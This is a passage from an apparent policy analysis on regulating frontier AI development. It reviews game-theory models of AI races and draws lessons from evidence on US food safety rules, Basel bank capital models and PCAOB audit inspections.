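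In one version of the model, a regulator has a 50% chance each round of catching an unsafe developer, which then loses that round's income. This penalty does not stop unsafe development from spreading in the middle range, because a developer risks at most 4 in income each round, while the final prize of 10,000 is worth 100 for each of the race's 100 rounds. Such a penalty matters much more in long races, where the income earned along the way outweighs the prize.

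Slowing a developer down is more effective because it reduces the developer's chance of winning. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) model careful developers who can slow an unsafe rival, for instance by reporting misconduct or refusing to collaborate, though this also slows them somewhat. Such punishment reduces unsafe development when the risk of disaster is in the middle range. But when the risk is low, punishment that slows the rival a lot and the punisher little also suppresses fast development that would have left the group better off. Rewards that speed up careful developers avoid this problem, though they are usually less effective in the middle range. Han, Pereira and colleagues therefore favour rewards when the risk is unknown and penalties when it is clearly high.

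Voluntary commitments are another way to avoid punishing too much. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), developers may promise each other to act safely, and only those that break the promise are punished, by their rival or by an institution. This works partly because careful developers stop being careful when the other side refuses to commit, so refusing brings no advantage. Commitments reduce unsafe development in the middle range without suppressing it where the risk is low.

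These welfare results count only what happens to the developers. The ranges in the 2019 paper are similar when the competitors share the damage from a disaster, but harm to people outside the race is still left out. If each disaster also cost outsiders as much as one developer would earn in a careful race, care would be better for society once the chance of disaster exceeded 20%, rather than 33%. Greater harm would lower the threshold further. The case for letting developers opt out of a safety commitment is therefore weakest for the accidents that most concern regulators of frontier AI.

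### Liability, taxes and approval

Liability can fail in a race even when every competitor fears a catastrophe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. A catastrophe would hurt both equally, whoever deployed first. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) explains that the expected loss therefore cancels out when a player compares leading with following. If leading is worth 10, following is worth 1 and both face an expected loss of 20, the leader ends up with −10 and the follower with −19. Each prefers to lead, although both would be better off if neither deployed.

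According to the 2025 paper, a large enough private liability prevents such a race by making unsafe deployment more expensive for the player that chooses it. Sharing the prize also helps because it reduces the reward for being first. The paper argues that liability would still deter developers even though nobody may be able to enforce it after an existential catastrophe. It is hard to see why it would deter a developer that knows it will never have to pay.

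A tax collected before any disaster avoids this difficulty. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that might turn out to be harmful. Their model has one firm in each sector, so it contains no race. Slow adoption gives society time to learn whether a disaster is coming before too many sectors have made irreversible changes. In an example with a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous, full adoption takes about 40 years on the best path. It takes almost 60 if the technology improves faster, because the possible damage grows with the technology's capabilities.

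To stop firms from adopting too quickly, the tax must equal the expected damage that each firm does not bear itself. If a disaster would cause damage worth four times a sector's output, and the firm would bear half of it, the tax would start at about 71% of the sector's output under the parameters used for the 40-year path.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a single tax rate for all sectors delays adoption but cannot change which sectors adopt first. If the most harmful uses are also the most profitable, temporarily banning the technology in the sectors where it could do the most harm can therefore work better than a uniform tax. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed however widely firms use the technology. If use itself reveals the danger, some early use becomes more valuable.

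Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, include this kind of learning in a model with one developer. The developer can release its product to a limited number of users before deciding whether to release it to everyone. If the developer and the regulator agree about the risk, making the developer pay for all the harm leads to the right decision. If the developer is more optimistic than the regulator, liability is too weak, as Shavell found for firms that underestimate the harm. Suppose a product would earn 50, and the regulator expects it to cause harm of 100 while the developer expects only 20. The developer releases it because it expects to earn more than it will have to pay for the harm.

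A tax based on the regulator's estimate would also have to correct for the developer's beliefs, which the regulator cannot observe. The best policy in the model is a compulsory trial with a limited number of users, after which the regulator approves or blocks wider release. This policy still works when the developer's liability is limited. In an earlier version, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) found that neither approval nor compulsory testing was enough by itself, but that testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome.

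The newer result depends on measuring welfare by the regulator's own estimate of the risk, so a regulator that controls release makes the right decision almost by definition. A regulator that was too optimistic or too fearful would do less well. The developer in the model also has no rivals, so it loses some early sales during a trial but can't fall behind in a race.

### Limits of the models

Much of this work assumes that the winner takes nearly everything. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticises this assumption and the models' neglect of the social context of AI development. If several competing AI products survive, as they may, a developer that comes second would lose much less than these models assume. Askell and colleagues raise another difficulty. A company may neglect safety unintentionally, and its rivals may be unable to tell whether it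 has kept an agreement.

Researchers have begun to test how people play such games. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) finds that players who fall behind tend to turn to unsafe development, but this finding came from exploratory analysis and needs a fresh test. In the two-player game, as *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes it, an unsafe choice moves a company forward 1.5 steps and a safe one moves it 1. A race lasts nine rounds on average, and every unsafe choice adds to the chance that the company loses everything. The experiment left out harm to outsiders, and *Falling Behind* lists monitoring and liability among the extensions still to try.

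The largest gap in the models of Han and colleagues is the data needed to apply them. To know whether a penalty would raise or lower welfare, a regulator would need to know how much speed developers gain by skipping precautions and how likely a disaster is. Han and colleagues acknowledge that such data are scarce when a technology is new and may arrive only after it is too widespread to control easily.

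## Studies of food safety standards before and after they took effect

Food regulators have much of the data that AI regulators lack. American officials have tested raw chicken for Salmonella, bacteria that cause food poisoning, since 1998, and health authorities count the people who fall ill. Such data have allowed economists to compare contamination and illness before and after three federal rules took effect. The meat and poultry rule and the juice rule require HACCP, a method for finding and monitoring the steps in production where food can become unsafe. The egg rule requires specific measures on farms.

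### How HACCP works in one plant

In this invented example, a factory cooks hamburger patties and sells them to restaurants. *The Promise and Problems of HACCP*, the Consumer Federation of America's review of the American system, lists seven steps that such a factory would follow.

1. The managers analyse the hazards. Raw beef can carry E. coli O157:H7, a dangerous strain of gut bacteria.
2. They identify the critical control points, where the factory can remove or reduce a hazard. The main one here is the oven.
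3. They set a critical limit for each of these points, such as at least 155°F (68°C) at the centre of every patty.
4. They arrange monitoring. A worker measures several patties every 30 minutes.
5. They decide in advance how to correct a failure. If a patty reaches only 150°F, the worker stops the line, and the factory recooks or destroys everything made since the last good reading.
6. They verify that the system works, for instance by checking the thermometer and sending some patties to a laboratory.
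7. They keep records of the readings, failures and corrections, which a government inspector can examine later.

In January 1993, four people died and more than 500 fell ill, mostly after eating hamburgers from the restaurant chain Jack in the Box. According to the Economic Research Service of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), investigators concluded that employees in Washington State had cooked burgers below the state's 155°F standard. The critical limit already existed, but such a limit protects people only if someone checks the temperature and acts on a low reading.

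A factory can also follow its plan perfectly and still sell unsafe food if the plan is wrong. According to the *Constituent Update* (2026), a bulletin from USDA's Food Safety and Inspection Service, a control point needs both scientific support that the treatment works under stated conditions and a demonstration that the plant can achieve those conditions on its own production line.

A slaughterhouse that sells raw chicken can wash, chill and treat the carcasses but not cook them, so some Salmonella usually survives. The 1996 meat and poultry rule therefore combined a process standard, the HACCP plan, with a performance standard for Salmonella. A chicken plant met the performance standard if no more than 12 carcasses in a set of 51 tested positive.

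FSIS's 1995 draft rule would have required slaughterhouses to treat every carcass against microbes, chill carcasses within set times and test daily for Salmonella. The industry argued that plants should choose their own controls, and FSIS dropped all three requirements. Under the final rule, plants test for ordinary E. coli, a sign of faecal contamination, and FSIS tests for Salmonella.

### Chicken after the 1996 rule

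FSIS found Salmonella on 20% of chicken carcasses before the rule and on 10.9% in the first year under HACCP. USDA called the early results encouraging but cautioned that the plants were not a random sample and that HACCP was unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

Michael Williams and Eric Ebel, two FSIS researchers, later used a model combining data on human illness with surveys of slaughterhouses to estimate how the cleaner chicken affected public health. According to the NCC Washington Report (2012), a chicken industry newsletter, the proportion of contaminated carcasses fell by 56% between 1995 and 2000, and chicken caused at least 190,000 fewer cases of salmonellosis (illness from Salmonella) in 2000 than in 1995. Contamination fell by only another 13% between 2000 and 2007, and the estimated effect of that fall on illness was not statistically significant.

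Most of those 190,000 cases would not have appeared in any record. American laboratories confirm about 40,000 cases of salmonellosis a year, and Food Safety News' *HACCP Credited for Reducing Salmonella Cases from Chicken* (2012) reports an official estimate that the true number may be 30 or more times higher. At 30 infections for each confirmed case, 190,000 infections correspond to about 6,300 confirmed cases. The 190,000 figure therefore depends heavily on how many cases go unrecorded.

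The effect of HACCP is also hard to separate from other changes in those years. The Consumer Federation of America mentions better farming practices, egg safety programmes, public education and changes in how people bought and ate food. After FSIS proposed a stricter limit for chicken in 2010, critics objected that rates of human illness had not followed the agency's chicken test results. FSIS replied that a fall in illness from chicken could be hidden by a rise from another food, and that comparing particular Salmonella strains in chickens and patients would be more informative. WATTAgNet's *Will tougher Salmonella standards for poultry reduce human illness* pointed out that a single strain can also come from several foods, so the same problem could arise when comparing strains.

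Ollinger and Moore (2009), in *The Interplay of Regulation and Market Incentives in Providing Food Safety*, used data from 2000 to estimate how much required procedures and managers' own choices each contributed to Salmonella control in cattle, pig, chicken and ground beef plants. They measured the first by how well each plant carried out the required cleaning and HACCP tasks, and the second by its managers' choices of equipment, staffing and contracts. They attributed about two-thirds of the reduction in positive samples to managers' choices and one-third to the required procedures. In about a quarter of plants, however, the required procedures accounted for half or more.

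Nearly half of the managers' contribution came from contracts in which a large customer offered higher prices or guaranteed purchases in exchange for safer meat. The managers' two-thirds share of the reduction cannot all be credited to the market, because Ollinger and Moore count anything not prescribed by a process rule as management's own action, including equipment that a plant bought to meet the government's Salmonella limit. Their study also compares plants within one year, so it cannot fully separate the effect of good equipment from that of careful managers who do many things well.

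### Juice and eggs

Difference-in-differences accounts for other changes that happen at the same time as a rule by comparing the change in a group the rule affects with the change in a similar group it doesn't affect. Suppose illnesses from juice fall from 1,000 a year to 400 after a new rule, while illnesses from comparable foods without a new rule fall from 1,000 to 800. Juice illnesses fell by 600, but they would probably have fallen by 200 without the rule, as illnesses from the other foods did, so the estimated effect of the rule is a reduction of 400 illnesses a year.

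This comparison works only if illnesses from juice and from the other foods would have changed by the same amount without the rule. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption. Researchers can check whether the two moved together before the rule, but nobody can observe what would have happened afterward without it.

Minor and Parrett (2017), in *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP*, applied the method to records of illnesses and outbreaks from 1998 to 2008. They found that the juice rule of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) prevented between 462 and 508 illnesses a year and that its benefits compared favourably with its estimated cost. This total is much smaller than the chicken estimate of 190,000, but it is based on reported illnesses, whereas the chicken estimate includes unreported infections.

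The evidence on eggs is less consistent. The FDA's *Prevention of Salmonella Enteritidis in Shell Eggs During Production, Storage, and Transportation* (2009) requires producers to prevent contamination by Salmonella Enteritidis, a strain common in eggs, and to keep records. Producers must, for example, disinfect henhouses that test positive and refrigerate eggs within 36 hours of laying. The FDA had proposed the rule in 2004.

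Minor and Parrett (2016) studied the Food and Drug Administration's proposed egg rule retrospectively and found between 308 and 434 fewer egg-related Salmonella illnesses a year. There were fewer outbreaks, but the average outbreak was no smaller. *A Retrospective Review of the Food and Drug Administration's Proposed Egg Rule* (2014), an earlier version of the study, put the reduction at 410 to 516 and attributed it to the proposal's publication. The data end in 2008, before the final rule existed.

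*How Effective Are Federal Food Safety Regulations?* (Lutter, 2015) studied the final egg rule, which the FDA had predicted would prevent about 79,000 illnesses a year (range 30,000 to 191,000). Lutter compared illness from Salmonella Enteritidis with illness from other Salmonella strains. If the rule was working, illness from the other strains should have changed much less. The data ruled out an effect as large as 79,000 illnesses a year but were also consistent with no effect.

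Both results could be right. If farmers changed their practices after the 2004 proposal, illness would have fallen before 2009, leaving less for the final rule to prevent. Food Safety News' *Egg Producers Implement New Salmonella Controls* reports a trade association's statement that producers were already introducing new safety measures while they waited for the final rule. This is only modest support, because the association had an interest in making the rule look unnecessary.

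The studies also counted different illnesses. Minor and Parrett looked at those linked to eggs, while Lutter looked at all illness from a strain that people can also catch from chicken. An effect of a few hundred reported cases could easily be too small to detect in that larger total. Even if each of Minor and Parrett's 434 illnesses represented 30 infections, the reduction would be about 13,000 a year, less than half the low end of the FDA's range. Lutter's failure to rule out zero effect is therefore compatible with a real benefit much smaller than the FDA had forecast.

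### How the chicken standard aged

The limit of 12 positive carcasses in 51 stayed in place until 2011. FSIS had chosen it so that a plant with the industry's earlier contamination rate would pass 80% of the time. By 2000, many plants had much lower rates. If the chance of contamination is the same for every carcass, a plant with Salmonella on 14% of its birds would pass about 98% of the time.

FSIS based the limit on past performance, so it could tighten the limit only if the industry improved. Ollinger and Bovay argue in *Producer Response to Public Disclosure of Food-Safety Information* that this gave plants that wanted a lax standard a reason not to improve. But one plant has little influence on an industry average. A plant already below the limit also gained nothing from the regulator by improving further, and this simpler explanation may matter more.

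Enforcement was weak as well. In 2001, a federal appeals court ruled in a case involving the Texas ground beef processor Supreme Beef that FSIS could not close a plant just because it failed Salmonella tests. The bacteria may already be in the meat when it reaches the processor, so a failed test does not prove that the plant is dirty. FSIS could still increase its scrutiny of a plant that kept failing.

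The share of chicken samples that tested positive for Salmonella rose from 9.1% in 2000 to 16.3% in 2005. This probably exaggerates the deterioration, because FSIS tested the worse plants more often, but the average across plants still did not improve, staying at about 12% from 2001 to 2006. The share for ground beef fell from 3.3% in 2000 to 1.1% in 2005, although the court's ruling applied to beef too, so the loss of enforcement power cannot fully explain what happened in chicken. One difference is that in 1994 FSIS had banned the sale of ground beef known to contain E. coli O157:H7, and beef companies invested heavily in keeping it out. Some of that investment probably reduced Salmonella as well.

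### Publishing each plant's results

FSIS then tried publicity. In 2006 it sorted plants into three categories and warned the chicken industry that it would favour publishing results unless 90% of plants reached Category 1, which meant no more than half the permitted number of positive samples. In 2008 it began naming the chicken plants that fell short. Ollinger and Bovay followed 185 chicken plants from 2000 to 2010, with 1,361 yearly results between them. Their counts show how the industry changed:

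| Years | Category 1: half the limit or less | Category 2: above half but within the limit | Category 3: over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2003 | 65% | 26% | 8% |
| 2004–2005 | 53% | 36% | 11% |
| 2006–2007 | 77% | 19% | 4% |
| 2008–2010 | 89% | 10% | 2% |

After allowing for recalls, news reports and lasting differences between plants, they estimated that the share of positive samples fell by 6 to 10 percentage points after the 2006 warning and by another 3 to 5 points once FSIS began publishing names. These estimates add up to more than the actual fall in the average, from about 12% to between 5% and 7%, because the model also includes an upward trend that would otherwise have continued.

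The threat of publicity seems to have had a larger effect than publicity itself. Plants with good or middling records before 2004 improved again after FSIS began naming plants, but those with poor records showed no significant further change. Ollinger and Bovay suggest that the poor performers may have sold to less demanding buyers. In their data, the worst plants had responded more to the closer government scrutiny that FSIS announced in 2004.

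The study has no proper control group because FSIS inspected nearly every chicken plant and the policy covered them all. Pig and ground beef plants faced no threat of publicity, and their results did not improve comparably after 2006. But they use different technology and had different trends beforehand, so the parallel trends assumption fails. FSIS also changed its oversight in 2006, though most of those changes applied to pigs and beef too. The timing is strong evidence that the warning mattered, but the exact size of the effect is less certain.

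Competition helped safety in this case because buyers could see which plants were cleaner, and many buyers had their own reputations to protect. About two-thirds of chicken plants already had contracts with stricter standards than the government's. Publicity would improve safety less where the victims are not customers.

In 2011 FSIS cut the limit to 5 Salmonella-positive carcasses in 51. In *Salmonella Control in Chickens*, Ollinger, Lim and Evans divided 164 plants into five groups by past results and followed them from 2009 to 2014. Only the second-worst group reduced its Salmonella rate after the new limit took effect, by about 4 percentage points, and the statistical evidence for that drop was weak. The three best groups already met the new standard comfortably. The worst group's rate did not change significantly, perhaps because failing carried no formal penalty and cost less than improving.

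The gap between the best and worst groups of plants shrank from about 13 percentage points in 2008–2009 to 3 in 2012–2014. Ollinger and colleagues think regulation may have contributed. But they ranked the plants partly on results from 2008 and 2009, and plants selected for unusually bad results tend to look better later even if nothing changes.

### American poultry rules in 2026

FSIS still publishes each plant's Salmonella category, and the existing limits still apply, but a plant that exceeds them can normally keep selling raw chicken. In August 2024 the agency proposed an enforceable limit. The National Chicken Council's *Salmonella Framework for Raw Poultry Products Critical Review* (2025) quotes the proposal, which would have banned the sale of raw poultry that contained both at least 10 colony-forming units of Salmonella per gram (roughly 10 living bacteria) and one of the strains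 most important to public health. The government withdrew the proposal in April 2025.

In June 2026 FSIS announced a voluntary pilot instead. Plants can measure Salmonella at several points on the production line, or add a control point proven to reduce it. ProFood World reports that, in return, FSIS may judge them on as little as 13 weeks of results rather than 52, and they can ask to do less of the other required testing. Marler, a food-safety lawyer, objects in *USDA/FSIS Would Rather Measure Salmonella Than Call It What It Is* that under the pilot FSIS is measuring the problem without deciding what to do about it.

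Better measurement would still be useful. Current limits are based on how many samples contain any Salmonella, regardless of amount or strain, even though some strains do not make people ill. ProFood World's *FSIS Shifts Salmonella Testing Toward Quantification* describes the agency's plan to measure the amount of bacteria and focus on the most harmful strains. But regulators cannot enforce a strict limit without a reliable test. In 2024 FSIS set a limit of one colony-forming unit per gram for raw breaded stuffed chicken. By June 2026, according to The Daily Intake's *Consumer Reports Requests USDA to Release Information Regarding Salmonella Testing*, USDA considered the testing methods unsatisfactory because they produced too many false positives, especially at low levels of contamination.

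### Why researchers could measure these effects

Food poisoning is common enough that researchers can see its rate change within a few years. Inspectors can also use a laboratory test for Salmonella in every plant, so researchers do not have to wait for people to fall ill. Because there are many similar plants, researchers can compare those that responded to a rule with those that did not. Even with these advantages, they could not establish how much illness the final egg rule prevented.

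Frontier AI has few developers and no agreed test for the risk of a catastrophe. In the earlier example, testing lowered a developer's yearly chance of causing a $100 billion accident from 0.2% to 0.1%. If ten developers each ran that risk independently for ten years, the chance of no accident would be about 82% without the tests and 90% with them. A decade without a disaster would therefore be very weak evidence that the tests had worked.

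## Studies of bank capital rules and audit inspections

Bank supervisors cannot test a loan the way a food inspector can swab a chicken carcass. The danger is that the borrower will stop paying in the future, and the bank usually knows the borrower better than the supervisor does. International rules therefore let large banks estimate the risk of their own loans, and tie the banks' capital requirements to those estimates. For company accounts, the company pays an auditor to examine them, and since 2003 an American public body has inspected the auditors. Economists have studied both arrangements in unusual detail.

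### Capital and risk weights

A bank's capital is, roughly, the money that belongs to its owners rather than to depositors and other lenders, and it takes the first losses when loans go bad. The Basel Committee, an international group of banking supervisors, sets minimum capital as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, which are the sum of a bank's loans after each is multiplied by a weight for its risk. A bank with €100 million of business loans at full weight needs €8 million of capital if the minimum is 8%. If the bank's own model halves the weight, its risk-weighted assets fall to €50 million and it needs only €4 million. The loans haven't changed, but the bank can now pay the other €4 million to its shareholders or lend twice as much on the same capital.

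The first Basel agreement, in 1988, sorted assets into a few groups with fixed weights. A shaky company and a sound one could fall into the same group, and since the shaky one paid more interest, the rule encouraged banks to lend to it. The second agreement, which took effect in Germany in 2007, let banks either keep fixed weights or, with their supervisor's approval, estimate the chance that each borrower would default within a year. A formula converts that estimate into a risk weight. Under an advanced version of the rules, banks also estimate how much they would lose in a default.

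*Do Not Blame Basel* (Arnal and Lannoo, 2026) sets out the case for using banks' own models. A sophisticated bank may measure risk more precisely than a rulebook can, and a bank with genuinely safe mortgages may deserve a lower capital requirement. Having to estimate its own risks also gives a bank a reason to build good systems for measuring them. HACCP likewise assumes that the firm knows most about its own hazards. But a meat plant could not use its HACCP plan to loosen the government's Salmonella limit, whereas a bank's estimates help determine how much capital it must hold.

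### What German banks reported

In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) tested how banks used this freedom. They used the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million, mainly for 2008 to 2012. Of the 1,603 banks in the sample, the 45 that chose to use their own models were large and held about half of the loans.

The switch took several years because supervisors had to approve the models one portfolio at a time. In the meantime, these banks reported default estimates for portfolios that had switched and those that had not, but the estimates affected capital only in portfolios that had switched.

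Suppose a machine-tool maker borrows from two of the 45 banks. Its loan is in a portfolio that has switched at one bank and in one still waiting for approval at the other. Both banks estimate the chance that the firm will default within a year, so their estimates should be similar. Behn and colleagues found that, for the same firm in the same year, estimates used to determine a bank's required capital were 22% to 29% lower than estimates that were not. Correcting the lower estimates would raise the capital required for a loan to a typical borrower by 12.5% to 17.5%.

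The averages for all the loans made by these 45 banks point the same way:

| What set the capital requirement | Estimated default rate | Actual default rate | Risk weight under the model formula | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's own estimates | 1.8% | 2.6% | 49% | 8.8% |
| Fixed weights | 2.6% | 2.2% | 59% | 7.9% |

The banks underpredicted defaults by about 0.8 percentage points where a low estimate reduced the capital they had to hold. An earlier version of the study, *The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2016), reported an underprediction of 0.5 to 1 percentage points. The recession of those years does not explain the underprediction well, because it affected both groups of loans and the gap between them remained in every year to 2012.

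The banks also charged more interest on the loans they had reported as safer, which suggests that they knew about the risk. This evidence is weaker than the rest because the register does not contain interest rates, so Behn and colleagues had to work them out from repayments and company accounts for a small part of the sample.

Banks understated risk most for the loans where doing so reduced their required capital the most. The capital formula is steepest for the safest borrowers, so slightly lowering an already low estimate of default risk reduces required capital a lot. In the quarter of loans that banks rated safest, the average estimated default rate was 0.06% and the actual rate was 0.53%. Banks needed €1.90 of capital for every €100 of unsecured lending in this group, but the requirement should have been €6.10. Banks with less capital to spare also gave lower estimates for the same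 firm in the same year. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for the unsecured part of their model-based loans, an increase of 76%.

The errors were larger for loans made after the rule took effect. Banks did not cut their estimates for existing borrowers when a portfolio switched, a change supervisors would have noticed. Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud. Banks may simply have left out unfavourable information that was hard to verify, such as a loan officer's doubts about a firm's managers. Supervisors had approved every model, but they were checking hundreds of them, one at a time, and could not see the interest rates.

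The low risk estimates may instead have been honest mistakes. If five banks assess a firm and the most optimistic one makes the loan, only that bank's estimate enters the register, and it will tend to understate the risk. Behn and colleagues accept that this may have happened. But an over-optimistic bank should charge less interest, and these banks charged more. Under either explanation, the banks held too little capital for the risks they had taken.

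The lower requirements also helped the banks that adopted their own models to grow. They increased their lending by about 9% relative to banks that kept fixed weights. Only large banks could afford the models, so the rule favoured the banks whose failure would do the most damage. A bank that reported its risks candidly would have had to hold more capital than a less candid rival making the same loan, a disadvantage that can start a race to the bottom. Behn and colleagues did not try to assess whether the extra lending was worth the extra risk.

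### American banks and shared loans

In the United States, several banks often share one large loan. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared the default estimates that such banks gave regulators for the same loan. Their data covered 15 banks and 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013. Banks with less capital reported lower risk. Their estimates were up to one percentage point below those of banks with plenty of capital, a difference that could change the risk-weighted value of a typical loan by 33%.

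Plosser and Santos examined how each bank's estimates changed with its own capital, since some banks may just be bolder than others. The pattern remained, and it was stronger for loans to privately held companies, about which outsiders know less.

Unlike the German study, this one compares banks' estimates with each other rather than with actual defaults, so it cannot establish which estimates were right. Some of the banks were still in a trial period, when their estimates did not yet affect their capital. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, finds that differences between banks' estimates also reflect their credit models and access to private information, so a gap does not always indicate bias.

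The German method works because defaults are common enough to count, so it could not check a frontier developer's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe. The American method would be easier to adapt, because several outside teams could test the same AI model and compare their results with the developer's, although all the teams could still miss the same danger.

### A limit on what models can save

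Banking supervisors also found evidence that the models produced different results. Arnal and Lannoo describe an exercise, whose results the Basel Committee published in 2013, in which 32 international banks assessed the same hypothetical loans. Differences in assessment alone could move a 10% capital ratio by as much as two percentage points in either direction, although 22 of the banks stayed within one point.

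Closer supervision helped, but large differences between banks remained. Between 2016 and 2021, the European Central Bank reviewed banks' models, made more than 5,000 findings and raised risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, or about 12% for the models it examined.

In 2017 the Basel Committee therefore agreed on a limit, called the output floor. Once the floor is fully in force, a bank's total risk-weighted assets cannot be less than 72.5% of what they would be under the standardised rules. If the bank in the earlier example has no other assets, the floor raises its risk-weighted assets from €50 million to €72.5 million and its required capital from €4 million to €5.8 million, which is still €2.2 million less than the standardised rules would require.

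A bank that has reached the floor gains nothing by lowering its risk estimates further, which removes the incentive to understate risk. But it also gets no capital relief for replacing a risky loan with a safer one that has the same standard weight. A bank above the floor gets that relief and still has an incentive to understate risk.

Almost all members of the Basel Committee have adopted the agreement, according to Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel 3* (2026). The European Union is phasing in the floor, which stands at 55% in 2026 and will reach 72.5% in 2030. At 55%, the example bank needs €4.4 million. The European Commission asked in 2026 whether it should change the floor, and the European Banking Federation wants a looser version. Arnal and Lannoo oppose this. They argue that banks are complaining mainly about losing an advantage, and that there is no evidence capital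 rules have limited lending in the euro area. Britain published its final rules in January 2026, and most of them will apply from January 2027, according to Eurofi.

US regulators took a different approach in March 2026, proposing that the largest banks stop using their own models for most purposes other than trading risks. An output floor would then have little effect. Schroeder (2026) reports in *Fed set to finalize 'Basel' bank capital rules by end of year* that on 1 December the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision expected a final vote by the end of the year.

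### How the PCAOB inspects auditors

Until 2002, American accounting firms reviewed each other's work, usually every three years, under a scheme that the profession funded. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect accounting firms but still left companies paying their own auditors. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, oversees the PCAOB. The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years.

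*Real Effects of Financial Reporting Quality and Credibility* (Shroff 2015) describes how the PCAOB inspects an accounting firm. The PCAOB asks the firm for a list of its audits and selects some, taking account of risk. Inspectors read the working papers and question the people who did the audit. They check whether the auditors followed the required procedures, how they dealt with any breaches of accounting rules, and whether they were independent of the client. The inspectors also examine how the firm is run, including how it pays its partners and decides which clients to accept.

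The accounting firm can respond before the PCAOB publishes its report. The report describes serious deficiencies in individual audits but does not name the clients. A serious deficiency means that the auditor approved the accounts without enough evidence, though the accounts may still have been correct. Criticisms of the firm's general quality controls stay secret if the firm corrects the problems within 12 months.

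### Whether investors trusted the accounts more

*Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2015) tests whether PCAOB inspections made company accounts more credible. It measures how much share prices move when companies announce profits above or below analysts' forecasts, because investors who trust the figures should react more strongly to a surprise of a given size.

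The PCAOB began limited inspections of the four largest accounting firms in 2003 and full inspections in 2004. Gipper and colleagues compared American companies with US-listed foreign companies whose auditors the PCAOB did not yet inspect. Before the inspections, a 1% earnings surprise moved an American company's share price by 3.7%. Afterwards, it moved the price by about 4.4%, adjusted for changes among the foreign companies. The effect was weak after the limited inspections and stronger after the full ones.

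Other parts of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act took effect in the same years, and foreign companies may be a poor match for American ones. The smaller accounting firms provide a better test, because the PCAOB took three years to inspect them all for the first time and few other provisions of the Act took effect at the same times as these inspections. Gipper and colleagues compared clients of firms the PCAOB had already inspected with clients of those it had not yet inspected, and again found a significant increase. Gipper and Leuz had both held research or advisory posts at the PCAOB, although it did not fund the study.

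A stronger market reaction shows that investors believed the accounts more, which is useful only if the accounts had become more reliable. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) examines the audits more directly. Some foreign governments barred the PCAOB from inspecting accounting firms in their countries, even those that audited companies listed in the United States. Lamoreaux compared these firms with foreign firms that the PCAOB could inspect.

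The audit firms open to inspection more often warned that a client might not survive and reported serious weaknesses in a client's financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of managers manipulating reported profits. The two groups had not differed observably before inspections began, which makes it less likely that the inspected firms were better all along. More warnings do not prove better judgment, since an auditor who fears an inspector may warn too readily, but the fall in signs of manipulation is harder to explain that way.

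Shroff studied companies outside the United States that were not subject to American regulation. The PCAOB inspected their auditors because those auditors also had clients registered with the SEC. The quality of the companies' accounts improved soon after the inspections, but their borrowing and investment did not change significantly until the PCAOB published its reports, an average of 863 days after the inspections. Long-term debt then rose by 11.5%, from about 8% of assets to 8.9%, and investment rose by 10.9%, from about 4.6% to 5.1%.

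The delay suggests that lenders responded to the news of an inspection more than to better accounts. Investors may also have needed time to notice the improvement, though Shroff points out that earlier studies linked the quality of accounts to investment just one year later. The effects were larger for clients of less well-known accounting firms, whose reputations had offered lenders less reassurance. Shroff cautions that American companies are unlikely to see effects this large, since they already borrowed and invested more.

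These three studies provide reasonably good evidence that public inspection improved audits and made accounts more credible. None of them measures how many frauds or corporate collapses the inspections prevented. Lenders who trust an inspected auditor too much could lend more to a company that is about to fail, so extra borrowing is not evidence of safety. Gipper and colleagues leave out the costs of inspection, so their result does not show that the benefits exceed the costs.

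### The sharp fall in audit deficiencies

The PCAOB's own figures have recently improved a great deal. In August 2026 it published the results of its 2025 inspections of the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers), which audit companies worth about 80% of the American stock market. In September George Kramer, who had spent 12 years in the PCAOB's legal office, analysed the results in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). The share of inspected audits with serious deficiencies had fallen as follows:

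| Year of inspection | Big Four together | Ernst & Young |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 26% | 37% |
| 2024 | 20% | 28% |
| 2025 | 8% | 5% |

The PCAOB inspected about 64 audits at each firm. Kramer estimates a 1 in 14,000 probability that chance alone produced the latest fall for the four firms together. If the earlier trend had continued, the rate would have fallen to between 14% and 17%.

These figures could reflect better audits or less complete reporting. If 20% of audits had serious deficiencies in 2024 and inspectors reported all of them, a reported rate of 8% in 2025 could mean that the firms had eliminated more than half of their bad audits, or that 20% were still bad and only two in five of the deficiencies reached the final report. A change in which audits the PCAOB selected could also have lowered the rate. Any public body that inspected the auditors of AI developers would have the same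 difficulty interpreting its own figures.

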